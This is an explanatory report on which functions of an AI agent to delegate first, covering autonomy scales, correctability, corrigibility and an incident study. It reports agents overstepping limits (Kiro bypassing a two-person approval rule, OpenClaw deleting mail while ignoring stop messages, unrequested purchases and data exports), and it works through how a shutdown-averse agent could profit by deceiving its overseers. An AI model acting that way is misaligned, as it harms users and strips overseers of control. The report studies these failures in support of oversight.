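# Which functions of an AI agent should be handed over to autonomy first

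## Functions, levels and permissions of an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools such as a command line, a browser or an email account, whereas a chatbot stops after answering a question. For example, an agent assigned to clear a backlog of complaints opens the messages, looks up the orders, drafts the replies and, if its owner lets it, sends them. Its work divides into functions that people can hand over separately: perception (gathering and interpreting information), planning (choosing what to do and in what steps) and tool execution (carrying out a chosen step by calling a tool). An owner can make these functions autonomous in different orders, and the order affects how easily people can catch and fix the agent's mistakes.

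OpenAI opened Dots to subscribers paying $20 a month on 2 December 2026, as Forlini reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). Dots are personal agents that can browse the web, send email and make purchases through the accounts a user connects. Anyone who connects an inbox and a payment card to such an agent either chooses which of these actions it may take without asking or accepts the defaults.

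The word "agent" has no standard definition. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares definitions from two companies. OpenAI's is based on independence from the user, and Anthropic's on a language model directing its own process and use of tools. A system can have either property without the other. A fixed script may run all night unsupervised, and an agent that chooses its own steps may still ask before each one. Some users are confused as well. Lassiter and Bent cite a study by Shome and colleagues in which some participants misunderstood when they had to take over from an agent, and hesitated to give it instructions because they could not tell how far it would go.

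### One pass through the loop

Suppose a small company runs an agent that manages its support inbox and customer database. The agent can read messages, propose what to do, edit records, move items to a trash folder where anyone can restore them, send email, and permanently delete records.

A customer writes that every newsletter reaches her twice. The agent reads the message, searches the database for her name and finds two records. It interprets the matching phone numbers as a sign that both records are probably hers and the older one is a duplicate. It plans to copy the order history into the newer record, get rid of the older one and write to her. Then it calls the tool that edits records and reads the result. If the edit succeeded, the agent moves on to the next step. If an employee has locked the record, the agent has to interpret that result and may have to plan again. It repeats this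 sequence of reading, interpreting, planning and calling a tool until the job is finished, which can take many passes even for one short complaint.

The language model inside an agent acts by writing tool calls, which are requests that give a tool's name and its arguments, such as "edit record, customer 4417, new address". Ordinary software around the model reads the request and runs it, so the model never touches the database itself. Before a call runs, it can pass through a permission system, software that allows the call, blocks it, or holds it for a person. If the call is held, someone sees an approval prompt, a request to allow or refuse that one call. People who tire of prompts can store an allow rule, a setting that lets a whole class of calls run without one.

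The database search was a tool call too. Lassiter and Bent quote a description of tools as letting an agent pull information from an outside source or push information to it. Calls that only pull information belong with perception, since they find out how things stand, and "tool execution" is best kept for calls that change something. Either kind of call can be wrong in its details. MultiCAT-Bench, a test of tool use that Lassiter and Bent describe, marks an agent's response as correct only if the agent made no call where the task required none, or got every tool and parameter right where the task required one. That strictness suits the customer database, where a deletion with one wrong digit is still a well-formed call but removes the wrong customer.

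Planning includes two separate functions, proposing a plan and committing to it. An agent proposes a plan when it writes "I suggest removing the older record", and commits to it when it treats the removal as settled and starts on the first step. The reasoning can be identical in both cases, but the difference is whether a person has a say before the agent starts.

### Levels and stages of automation

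Engineers ranked ways of sharing work between people and computers long before language models existed. Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978) examines how the operator's role in remotely controlling undersea vehicles, especially their manipulators and sensors, changes with the degree of automation. It introduced a ten-level scale that researchers still cite. The table gives a shortened version of the scale from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens's *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (2000), with each level applied to the duplicate record.

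| Level | What the computer does | The duplicate customer record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | An employee finds it and removes it |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | The agent lists them: merge, trash, delete, leave alone |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The agent lists two: merge or trash |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The agent recommends the trash |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if a person approves | The record goes to the trash after an employee clicks "yes" |
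| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The record goes to the trash at noon unless somebody objects |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs people | The agent moves it and posts a notice |
| 8 | Acts, and informs people only if they ask | The agent moves it; an employee who asks finds out |
| 9 | Acts, and informs people only if it decides to | The agent moves it and reports only what meets its own criteria |
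| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring people | The agent tidies the database and takes no instructions about it |

At levels 2 to 4, the agent only makes proposals. The important change comes between levels 5 and 6. If an employee doesn't respond, perhaps because they are at lunch, this counts as refusal at level 5 but as agreement at level 6. From level 7 upward, no person decides beforehand whether the agent should act, and levels 7 to 9 differ only in what people learn afterwards. The ranking therefore combines two separate matters, who decides and who finds out. A company could sensibly let an agent act without approval and still require it to report everything it does.

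The scale also starts only when a computer offers options, after someone or something has already gathered and interpreted the information. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore divided automation into four classes of function: information acquisition, information analysis, decision and action selection, and action implementation. Designers can automate each to any degree, from fully manual to fully automatic, and can choose a different level for each in one system. To choose these levels, the researchers proposed looking first at how a given type and level of automation affects human performance, and then at its reliability and the consequences of the resulting decisions and actions. They put human performance first because automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. An employee who used to answer customers and now checks an agent's drafts, for example, has a different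 job and can make different mistakes.

In an AI agent, information acquisition and information analysis make up perception, decision selection corresponds to planning, and action implementation corresponds to tool execution. In the duplicate-record case, fetching the two records is acquisition, recognising one customer in both is analysis, deciding to move a record to the trash is selection, and the call that moves it is implementation. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, say the degree of automation is higher when it covers later stages of a task or leaves people less say within a stage. Experiments are needed to determine whether handing over the later stages does more harm.

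The boundaries between some functions are unclear. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, a framework written at ExxonMobil for governing agents, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) give the example of a self-driving car that detects an object, estimates its speed and path, and works out whether a collision is likely. Perception becomes reasoning somewhere in that sequence, but they doubt that anyone can say exactly where. The same problem arises when an agent sorts an inbox. Labelling a message "complaint" or "urgent" is interpretation in both cases, but the "urgent" label also largely determines who gets an answer today.

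### Why irreversibility cuts across the stages

An irreversible action is a tool call, such as sending an email, whose effect nobody can undo in the time available without unacceptable loss or expense. Moving a duplicate record to the trash and deleting it permanently are both tool execution, each takes a single call, and the same plan could lead to either. An employee can reverse the move with a click. Reversing the deletion requires a backup, and restoring last night's copy of the database may wipe out today's orders, a loss that can make the deletion irreversible in practice. The move also becomes permanent if the trash empties itself after thirty days and nobody has checked it by then.

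Irreversibility thus depends on the action and its setting, and can't be inferred from the stage alone. Zheng and colleagues treat the effects of an agent that commits changes to a source-control repository, where earlier versions of the code remain available, as reversible. The effects of an agent that issues control commands to an industrial chemical process are not reversible, even though both agents are executing a plan.

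Actions other than execution can also have irreversible effects. If the support agent looks up a customer on an outside website to understand her complaint, her name leaves the company, and the company cannot undo the disclosure. Advice can also cause permanent harm when people act on it. One system that Zheng and colleagues describe only recommends equipment for oil and gas wells, but once a crew has installed a wrongly sized part down the well, the mistake is permanent. An owner who asks only whether the agent may execute treats the safest and most dangerous calls it can make alike, and overlooks some of the ways it can cause permanent harm.

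### Autonomy as a profile

If each stage can have its own level, an agent's autonomy is a profile that lists one level per function. The two profiles below are for the support agent. Their numbers are only illustrations, because applying the ten-level scale to all four stages goes beyond what the scale originally described.

| Function | Stage | Reads and advises | Acts on a signal |
|---|---|---|---|
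| Perception | Information acquisition | 10: opens every message and fetches every record | 4: suggests a record to open; an employee chooses |
| Perception | Information analysis | 8: works out what the customer wants, explains if asked | 2: lists possible readings; an employee tags the message |
| Planning | Decision selection | 4: recommends one course of action | 8: chooses the steps, explains if asked |
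| Tool execution | Action implementation | 2: prepares a draft reply; an employee does the rest | 10: edits, emails and deletes without asking |

Both columns average 6. Averaging a ranking is crude, but calling an agent "level 6" also reduces it to one number, and the label would fit both profiles even though they fail in quite different ways. Under the profile that reads and advises, a misread message leads to a bad recommendation, which an employee may or may not spot. Under the profile that acts on a signal, an employee who picks the wrong tag can trigger a permanent deletion that nobody reviews first.

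In practice, the last row needs dividing further because some of its actions cannot be undone. A cautious owner might let the agent edit records and move items to the trash without approval, require approval before each email, and reserve permanent deletion for employees. A delegation order is then the sequence in which people stop requiring a human decision before the agent performs a function, or a class of action within a function.

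### Autonomy, capability and permission

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. It treats the level of autonomy as a decision that developers can make separately from how capable the agent is, though people easily confuse the two. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. The paper also gives the example of an agent that can call only a calculator but has a lot of autonomy because it runs constantly in the background without supervision.

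To show that the choice is open, Feng and colleagues vary only the user's role. The same model, with the same tools on the same computer, gets the same request each time, to help a user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

- As an *operator*, the user plans and does the research. The agent suggests search terms when the user opens a browser, summarises a report on demand and completes lines of code.
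- As a *collaborator*, the user edits a plan that the agent has drafted and splits the work with it, perhaps giving it the reading and keeping the data analysis. The user can take over any part at any time.
- As a *consultant*, the user comments on the plan and answers the agent's questions about what to explore. The agent does the work. The user can pause it and request changes, but cannot step in directly.
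- As an *approver*, the user sees the plan only for information. The agent interrupts when it needs a password, gets stuck, or reaches an action that the user marked beforehand as requiring approval.
- As an *observer*, the user can read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch, and can do nothing else.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts these roles to grade the risk of agents that organisations build for themselves, and traces them back through the four-stage model to Sheridan and Verplank.

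The five roles also imply an order of delegation, in which routine execution is handed over first, then planning, then actions with serious consequences. A consultant has given up most of the execution but can still change the plan. An approver has given up the plan as well but can still veto consequential actions. An observer no longer has that veto. Feng and colleagues say that their sketches of the roles are descriptive and recommend none of them as the best approach, so they are not arguing for this order, but anyone who moves an agent up the roles one at a time will follow it. They leave open how an agent can reliably recognise consequential actions, which the approver role depends on.

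Feng and colleagues' method for measuring autonomy fits less well with their definition of it. In an "assisted evaluation", testers first let the agent attempt a set of tasks alone. If it passes a chosen threshold, it counts as an observer-level agent. If it fails, the testers add human involvement round by round until it succeeds. This finds the least help the agent needs to do the job, which comes close to measuring capability, and Feng and colleagues want to keep capability separate from autonomy. The method would also give the top rating to a skilled agent whose owner makes it ask about everything.

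Zheng and colleagues keep the two apart by grading them on separate scales. Their capability levels run from C1, a model that recognises patterns when someone calls on it, through C3, an agent that can plan and use tools to complete a task that people have defined, to C5, a system able to run an entire operation. Their allowed autonomy levels, A1 to A5, describe what an organisation authorises:

- A1, "hands on": people call on the agent for single, bounded tasks.
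- A2, "instructions on": the agent advises, and people carry out every action.
- A3, "eyes on": the agent acts under supervision, and each action must have approval, be reversible or come with some way of limiting the damage.
- A4, "mind on": people set goals and limits and no longer follow the steps, some of which may be irreversible.
- A5, "mind off": people set policies, and the agent makes the decisions.

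An agent's capability limits its permissions, so an agent at level C*n* may receive at most A*n*. The level it receives within that limit depends on a review of the possible impact, how reversible its actions are, who is accountable, and what could reduce the effects of a failure. If the risk is unacceptable even at A1, the organisation should redesign the application before deploying it. Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to sit between A1 and A3.

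Two systems in use illustrate the gap between what an agent can do and what it is permitted to do. One finds and repairs missing data on a platform that collects live readings from drilling sensors. It can pursue the whole goal by itself, which makes it C4, but it runs at A3. The other helps engineers who must review about 20,000 field reports a year. It is capable of C3 but runs at A2, giving only advice, because nobody can check its output against an independent record and a wrong decision about a well is hard to reverse. The framework's developers applied it themselves in both cases, so the examples show that an organisation can hold an agent below its ability, but not whether doing so reduces accidents.

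The drilling-data system also shows that reversibility is hard to judge. Zheng and colleagues justify A3 partly because its repairs are reversible, but they also warn that a badly supervised job to refill missing stretches of data can corrupt downstream systems and quietly lower the quality of the data. A reviewer who grades only the tool call will see that the repair is easy to undo but miss that it is harder to undo what other programs have since done with its output.

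For the support agent, capability is whether it can tell a duplicate record from two customers who share a phone number. Permission is whether the company authorises it to remove the record, and whether the permission system enforces that decision. Autonomy is how much it does without a prior human decision. Any two of these can be mismatched. The company may have intended the agent only to edit records but given it a password that also allows deletion. Or the agent may have permission to send email unprompted but be designed to show each draft to an employee. Better benchmark performance changes capability but is not by itself a reason to change permission or autonomy.

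### Shneiderman's objection to a single scale

Most of the scales above run from more human control to less. Shneiderman (2020) argues in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* that such one-dimensional scales have misled designers for decades, because they imply that more automation always means less human control. He considers the four-stage model a refinement with the same fault, since it still makes full automation appear to be the goal. He notes that even Sheridan said in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected.

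His alternative has two axes, one for automation and one for human control. Airbags and pacemakers rightly combine high automation with low human control, because they must act faster than a person can. Piano playing is the reverse, as people want it to be. For complex tasks in changing conditions, he wants both to be high, as with a surgical robot that lets a surgeon make more precise incisions in hard-to-reach organs. Too much of either is dangerous. On the Boeing 737 MAX, an automatic flight-control system depended on a single sensor, and its designers were so sure of the system that it was left out of the manual and pilots weren't trained to override it. Unlimited human control also kills people, so a jet's reverse thrusters engage only after a gauge in the landing gear registers that the plane is on the ground.

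For a single decision about a single action, the trade-off that Shneiderman disputes is real. Either a person decides before the duplicate goes to the trash or nobody does, and adding a second axis doesn't change that. But deciding beforehand is only one form of control. The company can let its agent clear duplicates all day without asking and still keep a log of every action, a button that restores a whole day's removals and a switch that withdraws the agent's permission. It would then have more control over its database than when three employees tidied it by hand and took no notes. These means belong to correctability, the degree to which people can notice an agent's mistake, stop it, undo its effects and withdraw the permission behind it. They can grow along with automation if somebody builds them. Another means, modeled on the thruster lock, is a database that blocks the deletion of any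 customer with an unpaid invoice, whether the agent or an employee attempts it.

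## What it takes for a person to correct an agent

Suppose the support agent mistakes a customer's complaint for a newsletter and throws it away. To correct the mistake, people at the company have to be able to do four things:

- *notice* the mistake, whether from a log, an alert or the customer's second, angrier email;
- *stop* the agent before it treats more complaints the same way;
- *undo* the effect, at a cost the company can accept and while there is still time;
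- *withdraw the permission* that allowed the action, so that the agent cannot repeat it tomorrow.

Doing well on one of these four conditions of correctability rarely makes up for a gap in another. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Mellon study of reported failures, describes a financial firm whose agent exported 45,000 customer records in response to a request worded like routine administration. The firm had a log, but the entry appeared only after the data had left.

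The last condition is easy to overlook because withdrawing a permission does not undo damage already done. Withdrawal can also fail without anyone noticing. Wang and colleagues report that Microsoft's Copilot assistant kept returning cached content from GitHub code repositories after their owners had made them private or deleted them. Material from more than 20,000 repositories remained accessible. Somebody must also know that an agent has a permission before they can withdraw it. In December 2025 Amazon's coding agent Kiro, assigned to fix a bug, inherited elevated access that Amazon had granted an engineer for the engineer's own job. With that access, Kiro bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems, and it took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about thirteen hours.

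### The timing condition

People can avert a harm only if they are quick enough:

time to notice + time to stop < time to irreversible effect

The time taken to correct an agent is measured from its tool call. The support agent moves the complaint to a trash folder that empties itself after 30 days. The customer waits six days and writes again. An employee reads the second message the next morning, searches for the first and finds it in the trash, so noticing has taken seven days. The employee then stops the loss from becoming permanent by restoring the message, which takes about a minute. The total is well under 30 days, so the message survives, though the customer has still lost a week. If she had waited five weeks before writing again, the folder would already have emptied and the same tool call would have been irreversible.

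Suppose the agent permanently deletes a customer's record, there is no backup, and the call finishes in one second. An employee who happens to be watching the log needs ten seconds to see that the deletion is wrong and five more to press the off-switch. No realistic amount of practice would get those fifteen seconds under one. The company has to give the employee more time, for example by having the database hold every deletion for a day before carrying it out. Or it can require approval, so that the call waits until the employee decides. Approval helps only if the employee spots the mistake in the approval prompt.

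When an agent works through a batch, the condition applies to each item separately. If the agent permanently deletes one record per second from a list of 300, an employee who takes fifteen seconds to notice and stop it loses roughly the first fifteen records and saves the rest. The loss is the agent's speed multiplied by that delay. An off-switch is therefore worth having even when it is too slow to save the first item, and it matters more the faster the agent works.

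More autonomy can also lengthen the time it takes a person to notice a mistake. Wang and colleagues describe rising autonomy as a longer interval between the points where a person is involved. An employee who reviews the agent's work every evening may take a day to notice a mistake that a colleague approving each call would see at once. The agent took about nine seconds to complete one of the database deletions in their collection.

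### Correctability and corrigibility

Correctability depends on the agent, its tools, the systems it changes and the people around it, whereas corrigibility describes only the agent's disposition. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it, even though a rational agent would by default have an incentive to resist. Such an agent must at least tolerate attempts to alter it or turn it off, and preferably assist them, and it must not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should tend to repair broken safety measures, such as a shutdown button, or at least report the fault. It must also preserve the programmers' ability to correct it and any new agents it creates.

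People expect agents to resist correction because of a simple model in which an agent maximises a utility function, a formula that scores outcomes. For almost any such function, the agent scores higher if it keeps running, so it has a reason to avoid shutdown. Awarding it points for shutting down when somebody presses a shutdown button could counter this, but Soares and colleagues prove that the wrong award creates new incentives.

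Suppose an agent's normal work is worth 10 points, shutdown is worth 2, and there is an even chance that the programmers press the shutdown button. The agent then expects 6 points. If deceiving the programmers lowers the value of its work to 9 but cuts the chance of a press to one in ten, it expects 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 2 = 8.3, so it does better by deceiving them. If shutdown is worth 20 points instead, the agent expects 15 when it doesn't interfere. If alarming the programmers lowers the value of its work to 9 but raises the chance of a press to nine in ten, it expects 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 20 = 18.9, so it does better by alarming them. When shutdown is worth exactly 10, both tricks lower its expected score.

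That balance works in a small example. Soares and colleagues wanted a utility function that makes the agent shut down when asked, gives it no reason to prevent or cause that request, ensures that any agents it builds also obey, and otherwise keeps it doing its job. None of the proposals they analysed demonstrably met all five requirements. Nayebi (2026) still uses these five requirements to define corrigibility.

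Soares and colleagues described the AI systems of their day as "correctable", meaning that people who found a bug could simply stop the system and change it. This definition doesn't include noticing the bug or undoing its effects, and even a perfectly cooperative agent may be no help with either. In one incident that Wang and colleagues report, an agent was testing what it could do in a gym's booking software and removed a member from a waitlist. The member had no connection to the agent or its user. When somebody asked the agent to undo this, it did not resist, but it replied that it could not restore the member's place.

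The reverse also happens. Wang and colleagues include a conversation from February 2023 in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a journalist that it loved him and that he did not love his wife. He tried for two hours to get it back to searching the web, but it stuck to its own subject. Judged by its behaviour, the chatbot was unwilling to accept correction. But he could close the window at any time, and the chatbot had taken no action outside the conversation that needed reversing. Wang and colleagues still class this as a failure of control, because he had no way to redirect the chatbot, and the eventual remedy was a cap on session length.

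Relying on always being able to shut an agent down would be a mistake. Soares and colleagues think it unwise to build a system that wants to resist its creators but cannot, because an agent smarter than people might find a way around limits that looked solid. Corrigibility therefore matters more as agents become more capable.

Developers have begun to require that models accept human correction. In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models, which Reuters linked to growing concern within the industry (*Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control*, 2026). The 37-page draft is intended to guide model development from 2027 (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026). Models must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules (THE Journal, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code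 of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, 2026). These requirements apply to the model, but a user also needs a product with a working way to send the shutdown order.

### Failures in 695 reported incidents

Wang and colleagues studied how failures between people and agents change as agents act more autonomously. They searched two public collections as of 17 June 2026, the AIAAIC repository (2,249 records) and the AI Incident Database (1,505 records). They looked for the names of 98 agent products, an "agentic" tag, and titles containing "agent" or "bot". After removing duplicates, they had 950 candidates, which they checked against the original news reports. They excluded 135 that did not concern an agent, 52 in which the agent had caused no actual failure or harm, and 68 in which the failure did not arise between the agent and the people using or encountering it. The remaining 695 incidents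 date from 2016 to 2026.

They also read a random sample of 280 records their search had left out and found 23 that belonged in the collection. At that rate, the search missed about 230 incidents, or a quarter of the eligible total. All 23 fit the existing categories, so the omissions affect the counts more than the list of failures.

To build that list, two researchers briefly described what had gone wrong in 200 incidents, grouped similar ones, and revised the groups with their colleagues over more than sixteen rounds, ending with 12 failure modes. They also sorted every incident into two bands of autonomy, according to the role people actually had when the failure happened. In the low band (453 incidents), a person takes part in each contribution the agent makes. In the high band (242), the agent leads, and people only delegate the task, approve what it proposes or observe what it has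 done. When two coders independently classified 139 incidents, Cohen's kappa was 0.95 for autonomy and ranged from 0.74 to 0.93 for the failure modes, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

The table gives the number of incidents in each band. One incident can involve several modes. The last column, which is not part of the study, matches the modes to the four conditions.

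| Failure mode | What goes wrong | Low | High | Condition affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear agent role | People do not know that they are dealing with an AI, or in what role | 63 | 25 | Notice |
| Unclear provenance | People cannot tell where information came from or whether anyone checked it | 184 | 40 | Notice |
| Limited visibility | People cannot see what the agent is doing, has done or will do | 19 | 19 | Notice |
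| Insufficient control | People cannot easily pause, redirect or limit the agent | 45 | 36 | Stop |
| Boundary violation | The agent goes beyond what the user meant to delegate | 170 | 91 | None directly; this is the mistake itself |
| Failure goes undetected | Nobody notices an error before it affects later actions or people | 114 | 38 | Notice |
| No timely intervention | The failure is visible, but there is no real chance to prevent its effect | 6 | 54 | Stop |
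| Intervention or handoff failure | Somebody tries to stop the agent or take over, and it doesn't work | 25 | 17 | Stop |
| No effective repair | People cannot reverse the action or put the outcome right | 22 | 20 | Undo |
| Accumulated behavioural drift | The agent's behaviour moves away from its role or the user's wishes | 43 | 13 | Notice |
| Overextension of delegated authority | A permission given for one purpose spreads to others | 16 | 28 | Withdraw permission |
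| Unhealthy dependency | People come to rely on the agent for support, judgement or supervision | 49 | 5 | Notice |

All 12 failure modes occur in both the low- and high-autonomy bands. Wang and colleagues argue that autonomy changes the form a failure takes, and therefore what people can know, see, stop and undo. At low autonomy, limited visibility might mean that a couple did not know their Alexa speaker had recorded a private conversation and sent it to one of the husband's employees. At high autonomy, it might mean that nobody saw the instructions an attacker had queued in a trading agent until about $106,200 in cryptocurrency had left the wallet. Repair also changes with autonomy. When Copilot falsely portrayed a German journalist as the perpetrator of crimes he had reported on, the correction held for only three days, but only text needed correcting. At high autonomy, putting a gym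 member back on a waitlist requires the old place in the queue to be available.

High-autonomy and low-autonomy incidents differ most in how often nobody intervened in time. Of the 60 incidents with no timely intervention, 54 were at high autonomy. That is 22% of all high-autonomy incidents, against about 1% of those at low autonomy. These incidents failed the timing condition because the effect arrived too soon for anybody to prevent it. Incidents in which somebody tried to intervene and failed are spread much more evenly, at 7% of the high band and 6% of the low. Stop controls that don't work are evidently an old problem. One man's Alexa started playing loud music at two in the morning while he was out, and he could not stop it from his phone. His neighbours called the police, who went in and unplugged it. At an Australian telecommunications firm, a bot kept sending technicians on unnecessary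 visits while staff were trying to stop it, and halting the bot could not recall the technicians it had already sent.

Wang and colleagues do not infer from these counts how common each failure is in everyday use. Their sources over-represent severe outcomes, consumer products and English-language news, and rarely include failures that an organisation caught internally. Mistakes that nobody noticed are missing almost by definition, so the figures for noticing probably understate the problem. The high-autonomy incidents are also mostly recent, so the comparison is partly between older and newer systems. The low-autonomy examples are mostly chatbots and voice assistants, so it also partly compares systems that talk with systems that act.

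The two bands are too coarse for deciding which functions to delegate first. An agent whose user approves a plan before it runs is in the same band as an agent whose user reads a summary afterwards, though only the first user can stop the agent before it acts. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this.

They also argue that lowering an agent's autonomy changes how it fails but does not determine whether it fails. Their data cannot establish that, because a collection of failures doesn't record when agents worked properly. A low-autonomy agent might fail in all 12 ways and still fail far less often. They did not run the same model on the same task at different autonomy settings, which is the test they recommend to others. One of their examples shows why such a test would be useful. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31, whereas it would have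 returned a list if it had only been able to report.

They observe, more usefully, that people who regained control generally did so from outside the interface used to instruct the agent, as the police did with the Alexa. Limits that users set beforehand often failed because they were part of the same conversation as everything else and had no more force than any other instruction.

### Summer Yue's inbox

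Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, discovered this in February 2026. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) recounts that she had tried OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on a small test inbox before using it on her real one. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to" (quoted in Willison, 2026). That had worked on the test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to fill the agent's context window, the limited amount of text that a language model can work from at one time. This triggered compaction, which condenses earlier text to make room and loses detail. Compaction removed her instruction to wait, which had existed only as a sentence in the conversation and which no permission system enforced.

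The agent began clearing out Yue's old mail. In screenshots that Willison describes, she asked at 6:00 pm what was going on, then wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, while the agent went on running commands. She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes her telling the agent that it stopped only when she had killed all the processes there. She had noticed the problem quickly, and nearly all the delay was in stopping the agent.

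A plain "stop" might have worked. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* cites other users as saying that the word was a built-in OpenClaw command. OpenClaw's release notes (2026) for a test version released within days of her post list "stop openclaw" and the exact words "do not do that" as new phrases that halt a run. Her messages had therefore most likely reached the model as further conversation, when she needed software that would halt the run regardless of what the model did next. OpenClaw's *FAQ* now lists twenty English stop phrases, including all three that she typed. Each works only as a message on its own. By default, anything else a user sends during a run goes to the model as guidance. The FAQ advises users to ask the agent to kill any background process it has started, so stopping those processes still depends on the agent's cooperation.

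Accounts differ on whether Yue could undo the damage. Wang and colleagues write that the agent irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that it attempted to delete emails. A comment in one of the agent's commands reads "trash EVERYTHING", and Gmail normally keeps messages in the trash for 30 days. If the command did what the comment described, Yue had a month to recover her mail, and the three minutes of ignored messages, though alarming, did not determine whether she lost it.

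Afterwards the agent acknowledged that it had violated her instruction and said it would add her request as a permanent rule. Tom's Hardware explains that the file where it stored the rule survives compaction, so the agent is less likely to lose it. But the rule is still an instruction to the model, and it did not reduce the agent's access to the mailbox. To withdraw the agent's permission to change the mailbox, a user in her position would have to disconnect the account or reconnect it with read-only access.

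## Delegating perception, and the step from informing to deciding

The simplest argument for delegating perception before planning and tool execution is that an agent with read-only access to a mailbox cannot delete a message it misreads. If the support agent mistakes a complaint for a newsletter, the complaint is still in the inbox, and an employee who looks again can correct the label.

Another argument is that an employee who gets information from the agent but still chooses the action has to think about the customer's problem, and so should be able to take over when the agent fails. If the employee only watches the agent choose and act, they may lose track of what is going on. If so, employees lose little by handing over perception, and the danger rises once the agent also decides for them.

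Both arguments are partly true. Reading doesn't change the mailbox, but people act on what the agent tells them, so a misreading can still do harm. Human-factors researchers have run many experiments on whether people who choose the action stay able to take over.

### Eighteen experiments on the degree of automation

Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, compares automation to a tree: the higher it stands, the harder it falls. On this "lumberjack" hypothesis, a higher degree of automation helps people more while it works and leaves them worse off when it fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), summarise the meta-analysis of 18 experiments with which they had tested the hypothesis in 2014. ("DOA" is the degree of automation.)

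Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation on the same task, in fields such as process control and aviation. The meta-analysis covered how well people performed while the automation worked, and how well they did its job by hand after it failed completely. It also covered their workload and their situation awareness, meaning their grasp of what is happening in the system they are running.

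Some experiments measured how fast people found a fault and others scored their decisions, so the researchers compared rankings instead of raw results. Within each experiment, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and again by how well people did, treating differences in performance that were not statistically significant as ties. Then they calculated Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that compares the two rankings pair by pair. It is +1 if more automation went with better performance in every pair of conditions, −1 if it went with worse performance in every pair, and 0 if neither direction prevailed.

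Suppose people recover equally well when either of two simple aids breaks down, and less well when a third, more automated one does. Recovery is then better with the less automated aid in two of the three pairs and tied in the other, so tau is about −0.82. Tau would be the same whether recovery from the third aid's breakdown took one second longer or ten minutes longer, because it depends only on rank order.

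The table gives the average tau for each measure. The last column covers six studies comparing aids that only gather or analyse information with aids that also select an action.

| As the degree of automation rises | All studies with data | Studies that crossed from informing to deciding |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | +0.51 (16 studies) | +0.68 |
| Performance after it breaks down | −0.34 (9 studies) | −0.90 |
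| Situation awareness | −0.29 (11 studies) | not reported |
| Workload as people rated it | −0.24 (12 studies) | not reported |

More automation was associated with better routine performance and worse performance after a breakdown, and both results were statistically significant. The fall in workload was just short of significance. Five studies found a loss of situation awareness, four found no effect and two found a gain.

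The researchers concluded that the harm is most likely when automation begins to select actions. They attribute this to the generation effect, in which people remember what they produced themselves better than what they were shown. An employee who chose to refund a customer probably remembers why, and can pick up the case if the agent stops working. The researchers found no medium degree of automation that brings the benefits without the drawbacks. Where taking over by hand is a serious concern, they recommend that people keep some part in both choosing actions and carrying them out.

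### How much weight the −0.90 can bear

Only two of the six studies measured performance after a breakdown, both by Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2012) has a tau of −0.82, and a 2011 study has a tau of −1. Their average, allowing for rounding, is the −0.90 in the table. Two of the three researchers also worked on the meta-analysis, so no independent team has contributed to the figure.

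These two studies also account for much of the overall result. The other seven studies that measured performance after a breakdown average only about −0.17. The difference could be because most of the harm comes from letting automation decide, or because this team's tasks were unusually hard to resume by hand. Two studies are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

The researchers found the boundary only after the main analysis, when they were looking for what might explain the differences between studies. They also considered people's training and experience, the number of tasks they had to handle at once and the design of the display, but none of these made a clear difference. When several explanations are tried on 18 studies, there is a fair chance that one will fit by luck. Fourteen of the studies used students, and none involved an agent built on a language model.

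In the meta-analysis, "failure" meant that the automation had stopped altogether, which people usually notice. An agent that misreads a complaint carries on as usual. The meta-analysis did include cases in which people followed bad advice without realising it, but it counted them as poor situation awareness, for which the evidence is weaker. The −0.34 and the −0.90 therefore describe how well people take over once they know they must, and are of little use for predicting whether anybody will notice a misreading.

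The meta-analysis also included no study that compared a high level of automation at an early stage with a low level at a later one. An owner therefore cannot use it to choose between an agent that reads everything unsupervised and one that reads only what an employee selects but also recommends a reply.

Wickens describes an experiment that is closer to the case of a misreading. Participants steered a simulated robotic arm, of the kind astronauts use, towards a target using three camera views. Some steered entirely by hand, others also saw an orange line marking the path, and a third group had an autopilot that followed the line. Participants practised for several hours with perfect automation and then completed six more trials without a fault. In the seventh trial, the coordinates were wrong, so the line led into a table, and the alarm that should have warned of the obstacle also failed.

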